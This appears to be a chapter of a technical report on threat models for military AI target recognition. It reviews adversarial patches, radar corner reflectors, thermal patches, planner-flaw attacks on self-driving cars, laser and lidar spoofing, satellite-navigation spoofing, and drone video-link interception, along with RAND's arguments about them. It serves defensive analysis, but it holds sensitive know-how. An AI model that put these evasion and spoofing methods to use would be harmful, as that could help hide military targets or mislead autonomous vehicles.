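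In Woo and Lee's tests, the detector's mAP fell from 56% on clean images to 6% with a computed pattern on the car's roof. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20%, a drop of about 36 points compared with 50 for the computed pattern. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns, and not simple covering, were the main cause of the drop. Their objectness scores support this, but their mAP for roof patches does not. With three strips around the car, the random pattern still caused 29 of the 49 points lost. It caused less than half of the loss only with two strips, one on each side.

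A tester who leaves out the random pattern may therefore attribute an effect to stolen weights when a crew with hidden-box knowledge could have achieved it with a bedsheet.

Woo and Lee's paper also contains a table of outdoor results, but its values match those of Du and colleagues, whom the caption cites. The table is therefore not evidence of a second outdoor trial, although Shrestha and colleagues later cited both papers as evidence from the field.

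### A newer test with printed decals

Shrestha and colleagues carried out a new physical test in 2026, after first working in simulation. In the simulation, they compared computed patterns with ordinary designs of the same size, using decals small enough to fit on the roof of one vehicle. Against four object detectors, the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. It had a larger effect on some segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One of these missed 77% of the vehicles with the best computed pattern and 17% with the ordinary design.

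They also found that the colours their printer could produce were about 46% less saturated than the palette digital designers usually assume. Limiting the pattern to these colours weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others, so reduced saturation is not a general explanation for the gap between digital and printed patches.

For the physical test, the team stuck small decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each one with and without its decal. Scale models are acceptable here because an object a tenth of the size, seen from a tenth of the distance, covers the same number of pixels. None of the decals worked. From this the team calculated an upper bound of 13.3% on the true success rate, while the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

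The bound equals 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is the accepted chance of error. With the usual α of 5%, it corresponds to 21 failures in 21 independent trials. If the decals worked 12.1% of the time, such a run of failures would occur about 7% of the time. The test's result is therefore in the same direction as RAND's, but the test is too small to confirm it and provides no evidence about large patches or an attacker who knows the camera's position.

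*VFACamou* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the attacker, in which clothing with a computed camouflage pattern, designed for a drone's changing distance and angle, outperformed earlier designs in both digital and physical tests. The result may not apply to trucks, because a person bends and turns and is much smaller than a vehicle. But it suggests that designs that account for the drone's movement can do better than older patches.

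### Patterns of heat

A thermal camera records mainly the infrared radiation that objects emit, and paint that changes only visible colour may look uniform to it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) concludes that attackers cannot directly reproduce visible textures with hot or cold materials. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates per unit of area:

M = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, or how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter. An attacker can therefore change the temperature or the emissivity. For a surface at 300 kelvin (27°C), lowering the emissivity from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the emitted power by about a tenth, as much as cooling the surface by 8 degrees. The camera would measure a smaller difference, because lowering the emissivity also makes the surface reflect more heat from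 its surroundings.

According to *AdvDyn* (2026), patches with fixed hot and cold areas suffer from blurred edges and drifting temperatures outdoors, and they cannot adapt when the surroundings change. The paper proposes a patch whose emissivity changes electrically while its temperature stays the same. The crew could then respond to changing conditions, but still could not control when the camera captures an image.

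### Radar reflectors on the vehicle and elsewhere

The two classes are easier to compare in radar imaging. A corner reflector is three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back towards its source. Radar cross section expresses the strength of an echo as an area, and Zhang and colleagues note that a reflector one foot wide can have a cross section of 500 square metres. In the image, the reflector appears as a bright spot that can obscure nearby objects.

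The 2022 study tested reflectors only in simulation. The team trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in a public set of SAR images, made by pasting the vehicles into larger landscapes. They calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images.

| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
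| Reflectors at the centre of the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The second row represents control of the target, and the third represents rather aimless control of the scene. In this test, a prediction counted as correct only if it had both an accurate box and the right type of vehicle, so a tank that the model found but mistook for a lorry would also lower the score. The fall to 32% therefore does not mean that the reflectors hid 44% of the vehicles that the model had been finding.

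The test also does not show that scene control is useless. It changed the distance to the vehicle along with the class, since most of the randomly placed reflectors probably stood far from any vehicle. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the best positions for three reflectors on a few images, the search placed them close to a single vehicle. They do not report whether those reflectors stood on the vehicle or beside it.

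Retraining recovered almost all of the loss, but the test images had reflectors in the same central position as the new training images. An attacker who learned of the retraining could move the reflectors. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors either, but they expect that large enough ones could obscure a whole scene.

Positioned reflectors did better in later simulations. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, noted that earlier designs for reflector attacks assumed the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. They removed that assumption and computed reflector positions and orientations that should work from many directions. Their attacker still knew the recognition model and the radar's technical specifications. They scored the attack by its fooling rate, the share of images that the model had recognised correctly but got wrong once the reflectors were present.

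Four reflectors in computed positions on and near the vehicle produced an average fooling rate of 69.1%. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. Four reflectors in random positions, also facing four different ways, produced only 7.4%, so the bright spots alone did not explain the higher rates. When the attacker computed the positions on one model and used them against another, the results varied widely, and one of the five models was consistently harder to fool.

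These rates are not comparable with RAND's mAP. The model in *SAIPAS* received small images with a vehicle already in the middle and only had to classify it. The attack made the model misidentify the vehicle. A real system would first have to find the vehicle in a large scene, and the reflectors might make that easier.

Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor tactic because ordinary software can find the bright spots, which may prompt the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look. Lemeire and colleagues argue that the attacker has less need to be subtle because people find SAR images hard to read. Their argument is more convincing if the attacker wants a vehicle to pass as a less important one, while Zhang and colleagues' objection is stronger if the attacker wants the defender to overlook the place altogether.

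Lemeire and colleagues report that every evaluation in this field had been a simulation, so no experiment has settled the matter. A real reflector could shift in the wind, collect mud or stand at a slightly wrong angle. In their simulation, fixing the reflectors' angles in advance, instead of computing them along with the positions, reduced the fooling rate from 69.1% to 59.8%.

### Ordinary objects that stop a vehicle

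An attacker who controls the scene can also make a system fail when its recognition model is right. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) studied the behavioural planner of self-driving cars, the software that decides whether to continue, stop, turn or change lanes. The planner receives object positions from the perception software and usually applies hand-written rules. The attacker in this study could only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, or drive another car nearby.

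One flaw was in the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The planner checks whether the lane is wide enough for the car. It adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary object and, if the margin reaches into the lane, moves that edge of the lane inwards. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, the planner treats the lane as blocked. Boxes entirely off the road can therefore make it treat an empty lane as blocked, even though the perception software has correctly identified and located them.

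To find such flaws, the team built a testing tool called PlanFuzz. A car should stop for a box in the middle of its lane, so the researchers had to define excessive caution. They wrote down conditions under which a car should keep to its plan, for example that all added objects stay out of its way. The tool varied the objects within those conditions and searched for cases in which the planner abandoned its plan anyway. It had access to the planner's code, but an attacker who has learned of a flaw can exploit it with boxes alone.

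PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from two open-source systems. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. The team demonstrated three attacks using simulation and recordings from real vehicles. In some cases, the car stopped permanently on an empty road because of boxes or bicycles beside the road.

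A perturbation budget cannot describe this attack, and better recognition would not prevent it, because the attack does not depend on the model misreading the image. A threat model for a self-driving military vehicle should therefore include the software that acts on the detections. The results may not carry over directly, because Wan and colleagues chose these flaws on the theory that companies make cars cautious to avoid accidents and lawsuits. An army might accept more risk in an unmanned supply truck, and the truck's planner might then drive past the boxes, perhaps with a greater chance of hitting something.

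### A net, a decoy and a projected pattern

Some attacks are hard to classify as control of the target or of the scene. As a practical test, an attack counts as scene control if the attacker could carry it out without touching the target. Each class then corresponds to a kind of access that a defender or tester can restrict.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes camouflage nets as the conventional protection against aerial surveillance. A net draped over a vehicle is part of the target, while one hung from poles above it is part of the scene, even if the two look identical from a drone. The difference matters to the crew because only the draped net can travel with the vehicle. Similarly, a reflector standing beside a tank is part of the scene, even if its glare covers the tank in the radar image. An arrangement like the one in *SAIPAS*, with reflectors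 both on and near the vehicle, requires control of the target and the scene, and the threat model should list both.

A decoy parked beside a real launcher is harder to place, because the answer depends on which object is the target. If the tester wants to know whether the system still finds the real launcher, the decoy is part of the scene. It might draw the model's box away or merge with the launcher into a single detection. If the tester wants to know whether the system takes the decoy for a launcher, the decoy is the object under test, and its builder controls the target completely. The threat model has to name the target before anyone can classify the attack. Where it names the real vehicle, as most tests of hiding would, decoys count as scene control. (Decoys in large numbers serve a different goal, saturation.)

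The review of self-driving attacks by Shen and colleagues groups projectors with stickers and paint because a projected pattern changes how a vehicle's surface looks. By the test of touch, projection belongs to the scene class, because the projector can stand across the road and changes only the lighting. Guards who keep strangers away from a truck can stop an opponent from painting it, but not from projecting a pattern onto it from a nearby window. If the crew bolts the projector to its own truck, the attack requires access to the truck and belongs to the target class.

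## Control of the sensor channel

An attacker controls the sensor channel if he can make a sensor's measurement misrepresent the scene in front of it. He can send energy into the sensor or alter its aperture, the opening through which energy enters, for instance by sticking a film on the lens. If a truck's crew shines a laser into one drone's camera, the truck itself doesn't change, so a second drone elsewhere can still record it correctly. Repainting the truck changes the scene instead, so every camera in the area records the new paint.

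### How a sensor turns energy into numbers

Passive sensors, such as ordinary cameras, only receive signals. Active sensors, such as radar and lidar, transmit a signal and measure what comes back. According to Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, the two types receive signals in similar ways and often contain the same basic components. A measurement takes four steps:

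1. A sensitive part, such as a camera's chip or a radar's antenna, receives energy.
2. This part converts the energy into a small voltage.
3. Amplifiers strengthen the voltage, and filters remove frequencies that the designers regard as noise.
4. A converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and records each sample as a number.

Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, describe a sensor under attack with a formula that reduces, for the simplest sensors, to this:

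reading = k × (s + a)

Here s is the signal from the scene, a is the attacker's signal, and k is the sensor's sensitivity. The sensor outputs one number for the sum, which doesn't show how much of it came from the attacker.

Cryptography can protect a sensor's digital reading only after the sensor has produced it. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) points out that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the wiring that leads to the converter. If an attacker falsifies a drone's picture at the sensor, an encrypted link would still deliver the false picture intact.

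In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for active sensors, in which the sensor stops transmitting for brief moments. Any apparent echo during the silence must come from another source, and an attacker needs time to notice the silence and stop. But Barua and Al Faruque report that other researchers bypassed this check with a low-cost circuit. Rasmussen co-developed a version for passive sensors that switches the sensor on and off in a secret sequence. These methods can reveal interference, but they do not recover the true measurement.

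### In-band and out-of-band signals

An in-band signal is the kind the sensor is designed to measure. A false radar echo is in-band for a radar, and a visible laser is in-band for a camera. An out-of-band signal enters the measurement by a route the designers did not intend. Sound can shake the tiny moving parts of a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Wires inside a sensor can act as aerials and pick up radio interference. If the interference changes faster than the converter samples it, the samples can show a slow change that never happened, much as a car's wheels can seem to turn backwards on film.

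For lidar and pulsed radar, in-band attacks depend largely on timing. The sensor calculates an object's distance d from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, and dividing by two accounts for the pulse's round trip. A suitably timed false pulse makes an object appear where there is none. To make a real object seem nearer, the false pulse has to arrive before the true echo. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give this timing requirement as the reason for leaving such attacks out of their survey of out-of-band methods.

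Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between in-band and out-of-band attacks. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, divide out-of-band weaknesses into two types. In a cross-field weakness, the sensor responds to the wrong kind of energy, as when a gyroscope responds to sound. In an out-of-range weakness, the kind of energy is right but its strength or frequency is outside the sensor's design limits. They therefore count a blinding laser as out-of-band, while Giechaskiel and Rasmussen treat visible light into a camera as in-band. In a 2013 experiment, radio interference made an implanted defibrillator deliver shocks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen class this as out-of-band, but Barua and Al Faruque, who compare only the frequencies of the false and genuine signals, class it as in-band.

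The distinction matters for defence because a designer can shield a gyroscope from sound without impairing it, but a camera that blocked visible light would be useless. Of the 15 defences that Barua and Al Faruque list, six fail against in-band signals and seven fail against signals strong enough to overload the sensor.

### Denial and spoofing

Denial leaves the system without a usable measurement, and spoofing gives it a plausible but false one. An attacker can cause denial by dazzling a camera with light or jamming a radio or radar receiver with noise. Xiao and colleagues add a third goal, snooping, in which an attacker reads a sensor's data from the signals it leaks but gains no control.

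Every sensor has a highest reading, and the simplest form of denial is to overload the sensor by pushing it to that limit. Suppose two neighbouring pixels should read 100 and 180 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Laser light that adds 20 to both gives 120 and 200, so the edge between them is still detectable. If it adds 200, both pixels read 255 and no later processing can recover the difference.

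Overloading a sensor usually takes a stronger signal than spoofing it, but much less precision. Research on drone gyroscopes began with denial attacks. In 2015, researchers used sound to destabilise drones from 10 centimetres away, but could not control how the drones moved. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a later study in which researchers steered gyroscope readings from almost 8 metres away, in some cases for around a minute.

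The gyroscope matters to recognition because camera stabilisers depend on it. A stabiliser corrects whatever motion its sensors report, so false readings can make it shake a still camera. Xiao and colleagues add that feedback can also protect a system. Sound causes rapid, regular disturbances in a drone's gyroscope, but most of them don't affect flight control because the drone cannot move fast enough to follow them.

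A human reviewer can recognise denial more easily than spoofing, because a white frame shows that something is wrong and may prompt the reviewer to send another drone. But a minute of white frames may still be long enough for a truck to cross a bridge unseen.

### What out-of-band attacks require

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen sort experiments by the attacker's signal, which can be radiated electromagnetic energy, electrical interference along a wire, sound or light. For each experiment, they record the target, the distance and the effect, which ranges from disruption to control of the output. They identify five weaknesses that make the attacks possible: resonance, distortion in components such as amplifiers, poor filtering, poor shielding and insecure processing of the data. At the time of their survey, researchers had publicly reported these attacks only in laboratories. The longest distance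 in their table is 19.8 metres, for an attack on a microphone.

Xiao and colleagues classify attacks by signal, target sensor, goal, and the path along which the signal becomes a false measurement. They rate how practical each attack is by the attacker's prior knowledge of the sensor, the longest range researchers have demonstrated, and the price and size of the equipment. The table gives their findings for the attacks most relevant to cameras, drones and vehicles.

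| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Range | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound into motion sensors | Detailed | Up to 7.7 m | Usually too bulky to carry easily |
| Laser light that overloads optical sensors | None | Over 10 m | Cheap and hand-held in some studies, but a steady aim from far away often needs a fixed mount |
| Radio interference through the air | Detailed | Generally short, often 10 cm or less | Generally expensive and bulky |
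| Interference along a cable | Usually detailed | Over 10 m in some studies | Varies, and needs a cable that leads to the sensor |

These ratings suit a criminal attacker better than a military one. An attack gets the worst score for price if it costs $10,000 or more, which would hardly stop a state from protecting a missile launcher. It gets the best score for range if it works from 10 metres or more, but the drones in the patch trials flew tens of metres above their targets. A military tester would probably give range the most weight, and by that measure only the laser looks promising against a drone overhead.

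In this scheme, detailed knowledge means knowledge of the sensor, such as its model number and the frequencies it responds to. An attacker could know all of this and nothing about the recognition model, so a threat model should list the two separately. Most of the studies assume that the attacker has examined an identical device beforehand but cannot touch the victim's sensor. He has to judge success from outward signs such as indicator lights or the system's behaviour. A captured drone could supply the sensor knowledge, but a crew on the ground would often be unable to tell whether its attack on the next drone was working.

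### Hiding objects from cameras and lidar

The evidence on cameras is thin. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a 2015 study in which ultraviolet and infrared lasers had limited success against car cameras from up to 2 metres away, and only in the dark. Other researchers tried invisible lasers on different cameras and could not reproduce the result, possibly because those cameras filtered the light better.

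Visible lasers are a more likely threat. In *Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras* (2024), researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy tested a visible laser on commercially available drones, in the laboratory and in the field. Their scenarios covered surveillance, attacks and obstacle avoidance, with the laser aimed by hand or from a tripod. They describe a potential vulnerability based on first results, and do not claim that dazzling reliably protects a target.

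*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an out-of-band attack that used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a moving car's lidar. The attack succeeded in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) when the attacker's car followed the victim's at a similar speed, and in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%) when the angle between attacker and victim kept changing. The victim's car moved at less than 10 km/h for safety, and the attacker stayed within about 4 metres.

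The rates are measured per frame, and frames from the same drive resemble each other, so 500 frames are much weaker evidence than 500 separate attempts. The distance also limits who could use the attack. A hostile driver might come within 4 metres of an unmanned supply truck in traffic, but could hardly get that close to a drone in flight.

Laser spoofing can work from further away, but the attacker has to keep the beam on a small moving target. Most early demonstrations took place under controlled conditions. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) examines attacks on cars at high speed and long distance, where the attacker needs additional equipment to find the lidar, track it and keep the emitter aimed.

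Even a successful attack on the lidar may not hide the object from the whole system. The review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how such an attack could end in a collision. The missing lidar points make the system miss the object only if the lidar dominates sensor fusion, and the attack also has to continue with few interruptions while the vehicle is close to the object.

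### False positions

Other attacks on the sensor channel leave the objects in view but give the vehicle a wrong position. Many self-driving vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar measurements against a map. In road tests with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser signals to cause position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms it tested. The attack depended on placing the emitter well, and the researchers chose its location by calculating where the matching was most fragile.

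A later paper, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), reports an attack that succeeds wherever the emitter is placed. In a real-world trial with a lidar and a motion sensor mounted together as on a small robot, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three algorithms. A tracking device kept the emitter pointed at the lidar. The attack counted as a success if the calculated path strayed far enough from the path without an attack, so this rate can't be compared with the one in *PhantomLiDAR*, which is a share of frames.

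Satellite navigation is vulnerable in a similar way. A receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, and multiplies the times by the speed of light to get distances. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres. A jammer covers the signals with noise, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals, which lead the receiver to calculate a false position. Armed forces can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate, but an attacker can still jam them or rebroadcast genuine ones with a delay.

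A false position can make a system report a correctly detected object in the wrong place. The surveillance drone's model may draw an accurate box around the truck, but if the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong, the system can report the truck in the next valley. Robust accuracy counts only correct labels, so it would not reflect this failure.

Vehicles usually combine satellite navigation with other sensors, and a common method gives each source a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose the lidar places a vehicle at 0 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, while a spoofed receiver places it at 10 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. The weights are 100 and 1, so the combined position is about 0.1 metres. If fog or a featureless road raises the lidar's typical error to 2 metres, its weight falls to 0.25 and the combined position moves to 8 metres.

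Xiao and colleagues describe a case of this kind in driving software that fuses satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain, the software relied mainly on the satellite position, so an attacker who spoofed it could control the result.

### Whether more sensors help

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend sensor fusion as a defence, since an attacker would have to mislead several sensors consistently. Xiao and colleagues agree that attacking several sensors at once is hard, even sensors of the same type, because different models of motion sensor usually respond to different frequencies. Interference along a power cable is an exception, since it can reach every sensor on the same supply.

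The contrary view is that fusion gives the attacker something new to exploit. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser attack on a camera with lidar spoofing, and produced false objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They tested this only in a digital simulation, so the aim and timing that a real attacker would need remain untested. The example of the weights suggests that fusion protects well while the unaffected sensors are accurate, but that an attacker who can wait for bad weather or difficult ground may need to spoof only one sensor.

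According to Xiao and colleagues, recognition models often tolerate noisy or limited corruption of their input, so an attacker who wants a particular error usually has to take the model's weaknesses into account. In that case he needs control of the sensor channel and either some knowledge of the model or the opportunity to find a weakness by trial and error.

### RAND's argument about radar emitters

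Zhang and colleagues conclude that, digital attacks aside, using AI to recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images does not seem to add a weakness that an enemy would exploit. An attacker changes a SAR image by adding energy to what the receiver collects, either with passive reflectors or with emitters that transmit their own pulses. Zhang and colleagues expect that a cleverly designed emitter could place noise or false information anywhere in the scene, and so hide an object from human analysts as well as from the model. An attacker with such an emitter would have no operational reason to limit himself to noise that fools only AI.

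The argument has much in its favour. Radar deception is older than machine learning, and Zhang and colleagues note that the Allied and Axis powers kept countering each other's radio and radar devices in the Second World War. An attacker also does not need to know the model's weights to produce a convincing false image with an emitter. Retraining the model on other data may not help, because the image itself contains the wrong objects.

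But RAND did not test an emitter. Zhang and colleagues say emitter attacks might or might not work, and leave the question to a separate study. One difficulty is that the emitter must track the SAR sensor very accurately. If the tracking is slightly off, the false image might be good enough to confuse the model but too crude to convince an analyst, so the attacker could attack only the model.

The value of deceiving the analyst also depends on which images the analyst sees. In RAND's scenario, people review only the positive detections, so an attacker who wants to hide a launcher succeeds as soon as the model misses it. Fooling people too helps him only if they sample the rejected images or return to them later. But an attacker who wants a false launcher to pass review has to fool both the model and the analyst, and RAND's argument is strongest in this case.

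In the same scenario, the opponent also listens for radio signals, so an emitter may reveal the place it is meant to protect. The risk is the same for emitters that target only the model, so the attacker has a reason to choose paint, nets or reflectors, which do not transmit.

### A laser, a sticker, a repeater and a false satellite

A laser aimed at a camera lens belongs to the sensor channel even if it is mounted on the target truck, because it works by overloading the camera and could do so from any other spot in view. A headlight that appears in the image as a headlight is an ordinary part of the target, but if it is bright enough to obscure the rest of the truck, it also acts on the sensor channel.

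A translucent film with coloured spots, stuck on the lens, also makes the camera record something that is not in the scene, but unlike a laser it requires physical access to the camera. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude attacks that involve such access. A stranger cannot apply the film to a drone in flight, so the likelier attacker is someone in the hangar, and an inspection of the lens before take-off would probably reveal the film.

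A radar repeater receives a pulse and sends back an altered copy. It can make an object appear where there is none, whereas a passive reflector creates a bright spot at the location of a real object. If the repeater only returns a stronger copy of the pulse, the image may look the same as a reflector's, but the attack still belongs to the sensor channel because the attacker transmits into the receiver.

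False satellite-navigation signals are the hardest of the four to classify. They belong to the sensor channel when sent to the receiver's antenna, because the receiver measures arrival times, which makes it a sensor, and the satellites do not relay the drone's pictures or the model's detections. The genuine signals also carry messages, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude attacks on them because the receiver is an intentional communication interface. By that reasoning, false signals might belong with interference in the data link. An intruder who instead alters the coordinates on their way to the ground station attacks the data link.

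## Control of data links

An attacker controls a data link if they can block, delay, replace or alter data after the sensor records it and before the model, an operator or a weapon uses it. Data links include radio signals, cables and folders of images waiting for the model to process. Altering a folder of training images is classed as an attack on the training data. Satellite-navigation spoofing is classed as an attack on the sensor channel because it acts before the sensor records the data.

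Radio links also carry commands up to the drone. An attack that blocks only these commands falls outside a perception threat model, even if it brings the drone down.

### Five powers over a link

Suppose the surveillance drone sends its video by radio to a ground station, where the model runs. An attacker could have any of five powers over this link:

- Reading means copying the data without changing them, so it gives only knowledge. A truck's crew could see which road the drone is filming and stay under the trees until it looks elsewhere. If the video already shows the model's boxes, the crew could also see whether its camouflage works, and the model would no longer be a hidden box.
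- Blocking means stopping the data from arriving, for example by jamming the radio signal. The model receives nothing, and the operator will usually notice.
- Delaying means delivering genuine data late. A truck moving at 15 metres per second is 300 metres further on after 20 seconds, so a correct detection gives the wrong place to aim.
- Replaying means presenting old data as new. A minute of empty road from that morning could hide the truck while it crosses a bridge. The model would correctly find no truck in the images it receives.
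- Altering means changing the content. The attacker could erase the truck, paste in a second one or add faint noise. If the link carries detections instead of video, he could delete the box and would not need to fool the model at all.

A perturbation budget fits only the faint noise. A replayed frame is an unmodified photograph, and deleting a box changes no pixels.

### What the usual protections remove

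Encryption converts data into a form that only someone with the key can read, but an eavesdropper can still tell that a drone is transmitting. Encryption alone does not reliably prevent an attacker from altering the data, because a receiver with no separate check may decrypt altered data and pass on the result.

Authentication adds the check. The sender calculates a short tag from the data, a secret key and a counter that rises with every frame:

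tag = F(key, data, counter)

The receiver recalculates the authentication tag and rejects the frame if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot, in practice, produce the right tag for an altered frame, and the receiver can recognize a replayed frame by its old counter value. Detecting delay also requires a reliable clock and a time limit. Since the receiver discards rejected frames, altering a frame has the same effect as blocking it, which is easier to notice.

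A drone that processes video on board does not have to send it over the radio link, but an attacker who controls the link can still interfere with any detections the drone reports. If the drone acts on its detections without reporting them, the attacker gains nothing by controlling the link, but no reviewer can correct the model's mistakes.

| Power | Encryption | Authentication with counter and clock | On-board processing |
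|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hides the content | No effect | Protects video that stays on board, but not reports |
| Blocking | No effect | No effect | The model keeps its input, but reports may not arrive |
| Delaying | No effect | Detects it | Protects the model's input, but not reports |
| Replaying | Not reliable alone | Detects it | Protects the model's input, but not reports |
| Altering | Not reliable alone | Detects it | Protects the model's input, but not reports |

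These protections do not stop malicious software on the drone from altering a frame before the drone calculates its tag, or malicious software on the ground station from altering it after the check. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a committee of the US National Academies, recommended that the Air Force apply "zero trust" to all its AI systems. Under this approach, every user, device and program has to prove its identity and its right to use each resource. The committee included sensors in this requirement. At the time, the Department of Defense was applying zero trust only to its enterprise systems.

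### Drone video in Iraq

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to capture live video from American Predator drones. Officials blamed an unprotected communications link, according to the opening of the report, which Small Wars Journal reproduces in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009).

The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objects to calling the download a hack. The drones broadcast their video unencrypted, so the militants had no protection to break. People in Baghdad used the same software to download football matches from satellite television. According to The Daily Beast (2009), there was no evidence that the militants could control the drones or interfere with their flights. Of the five powers, the case therefore shows only reading.

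The US government had known about the weakness since its campaign in Bosnia in the 1990s, but the Pentagon assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. In a passage of the Journal's report quoted by Willison (2009), officials said that fixing it would have caused delays and raised the Predator's price. Some also worried that encryption would make it harder to share urgent data with allies.

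The computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggested similar reasons in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), though he was writing as an outsider. Equipment that could encrypt video was uncommon when the Predator was designed, and many ground stations had since been built without it. Keys were also a problem because a drone broadcasts to many receivers, and under a simple scheme an enemy who captures one of them can read everything. Bellovin thought the choice of whether to encrypt might depend on whether interception or mistakes with keys would cause more deaths.

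He was not persuaded that a weak, line-of-sight signal was safe. From a drone at 1,500 metres over flat ground, the line of sight extends almost 140 km in every direction, and a good antenna can make up for a weak signal. According to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), an unnamed defence official said on the day of the Journal's report that the military had already fixed the problem.

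### Interception and jamming in Ukraine

Reading the enemy's drone video has become routine in the war in Ukraine. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a pocket-sized device that shows Ukrainian troops live video from Russian drones. It transmits nothing, so using it does not reveal their position. Mint's *Ukraine's 280-g drone detector intercepts real-time video feeds from Russian Molniya UAVs* gives a range of up to 10 km on some frequencies. In *New Handheld Device Lets Russian Troops Hack Ukrainian FPV Drone Feeds* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a Russian marine says his unit's receiver picks up Ukrainian video from about 2 km away.

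The limits of these devices match the table. Mint reports that many current receivers work poorly against encrypted digital video and against drones that send video through a fibre-optic cable. It also cites a New York Times report that some Russian drones with on-board AI can operate without detectable radio signals. However, Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds*, writes that the software of an earlier Ukrainian receiver can intercept even encrypted signals. The article does not name the type of encryption, and it quotes the marketplace that sells the device as saying the signal must be analogue.

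Blocking is also common. Both armies learned to jam small radio-controlled attack drones and then turned to fibre-optic cable, according to Trud's *Руските Shahed с нова функция*, a Bulgarian article based on Business Insider reporting. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-linked drones now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. So armies have accepted the inconvenience of a trailing cable to escape jamming. But neither account distinguishes between jamming video and jamming commands, and only jamming video is an attack on perception.

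A third case involved access to accounts instead of radio signals. Ukrainian hackers say they broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian soldiers and watched drone operators' screens for more than six months, until February 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Пів року шпигували за дронами РФ* includes a screenshot of the picture from a drone's camera. The hackers could not steer the drones, so this is again a case of reading data without controlling the aircraft.

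### RAND's argument from network access

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that alter sensor data digitally. Their reasoning is often enough to dismiss such attacks altogether, if one adds a third premise to the two they state:

1. To alter pixels in transit, Red must first get into Blue's network.
2. Once inside, Red can launch more destructive attacks.
3. Red would choose those attacks over small changes to pixels.

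Zhang and colleagues use the first two premises to justify studying a physical attacker. They also call digital manipulation a large attack surface and accept that an intruder could alter data subtly while keeping access. They do not go as far as the argument's conclusion that Blue need not plan for small digital changes.

The first premise mostly holds for small changes. An outsider might disrupt or replace the picture on an unauthenticated radio link without entering any network. But adding computed noise to live video almost certainly requires a position inside the link, because the attacker must take each genuine frame, change it and deliver it in place of the original, 30 times a second.

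Whether the second premise holds depends on how much the intruder can access. The hackers who watched the Russian operators' screens could not command the drones, and another intruder might be able to alter only one camera's feed. The National Academies committee recommends dividing networks into segments so that damage in one cannot spread. Segmentation removes many of the intruder's destructive options but may still leave him one camera's feed, so the premise is weakest for well-defended networks.

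Even then, the attacker has alternatives to faint noise, such as replaying old video or erasing the truck. Noise is better if someone later checks the recording against another camera, because both would show the truck and the miss would look like an ordinary model error. But later processing, such as video compression, may remove the noise. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with sound, when recording and radio noise made their altered voice clips ineffective. Unaltered clips sent by radio were also too noisy for the transcription software, though, so the test is weak evidence about the attack itself.

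The third premise is the most doubtful, because a defender who sees open destruction knows that someone is inside. If the defender has a constant daily chance p of discovering a quiet manipulation, it will last 1/p days on average, or 50 days if p is 2%. An intruder might then have to choose between blinding a ground station for three days and hiding one truck a day for about seven weeks. He would probably blind the station if he were preparing a major assault, and hide the trucks if he were running a steady supply route.

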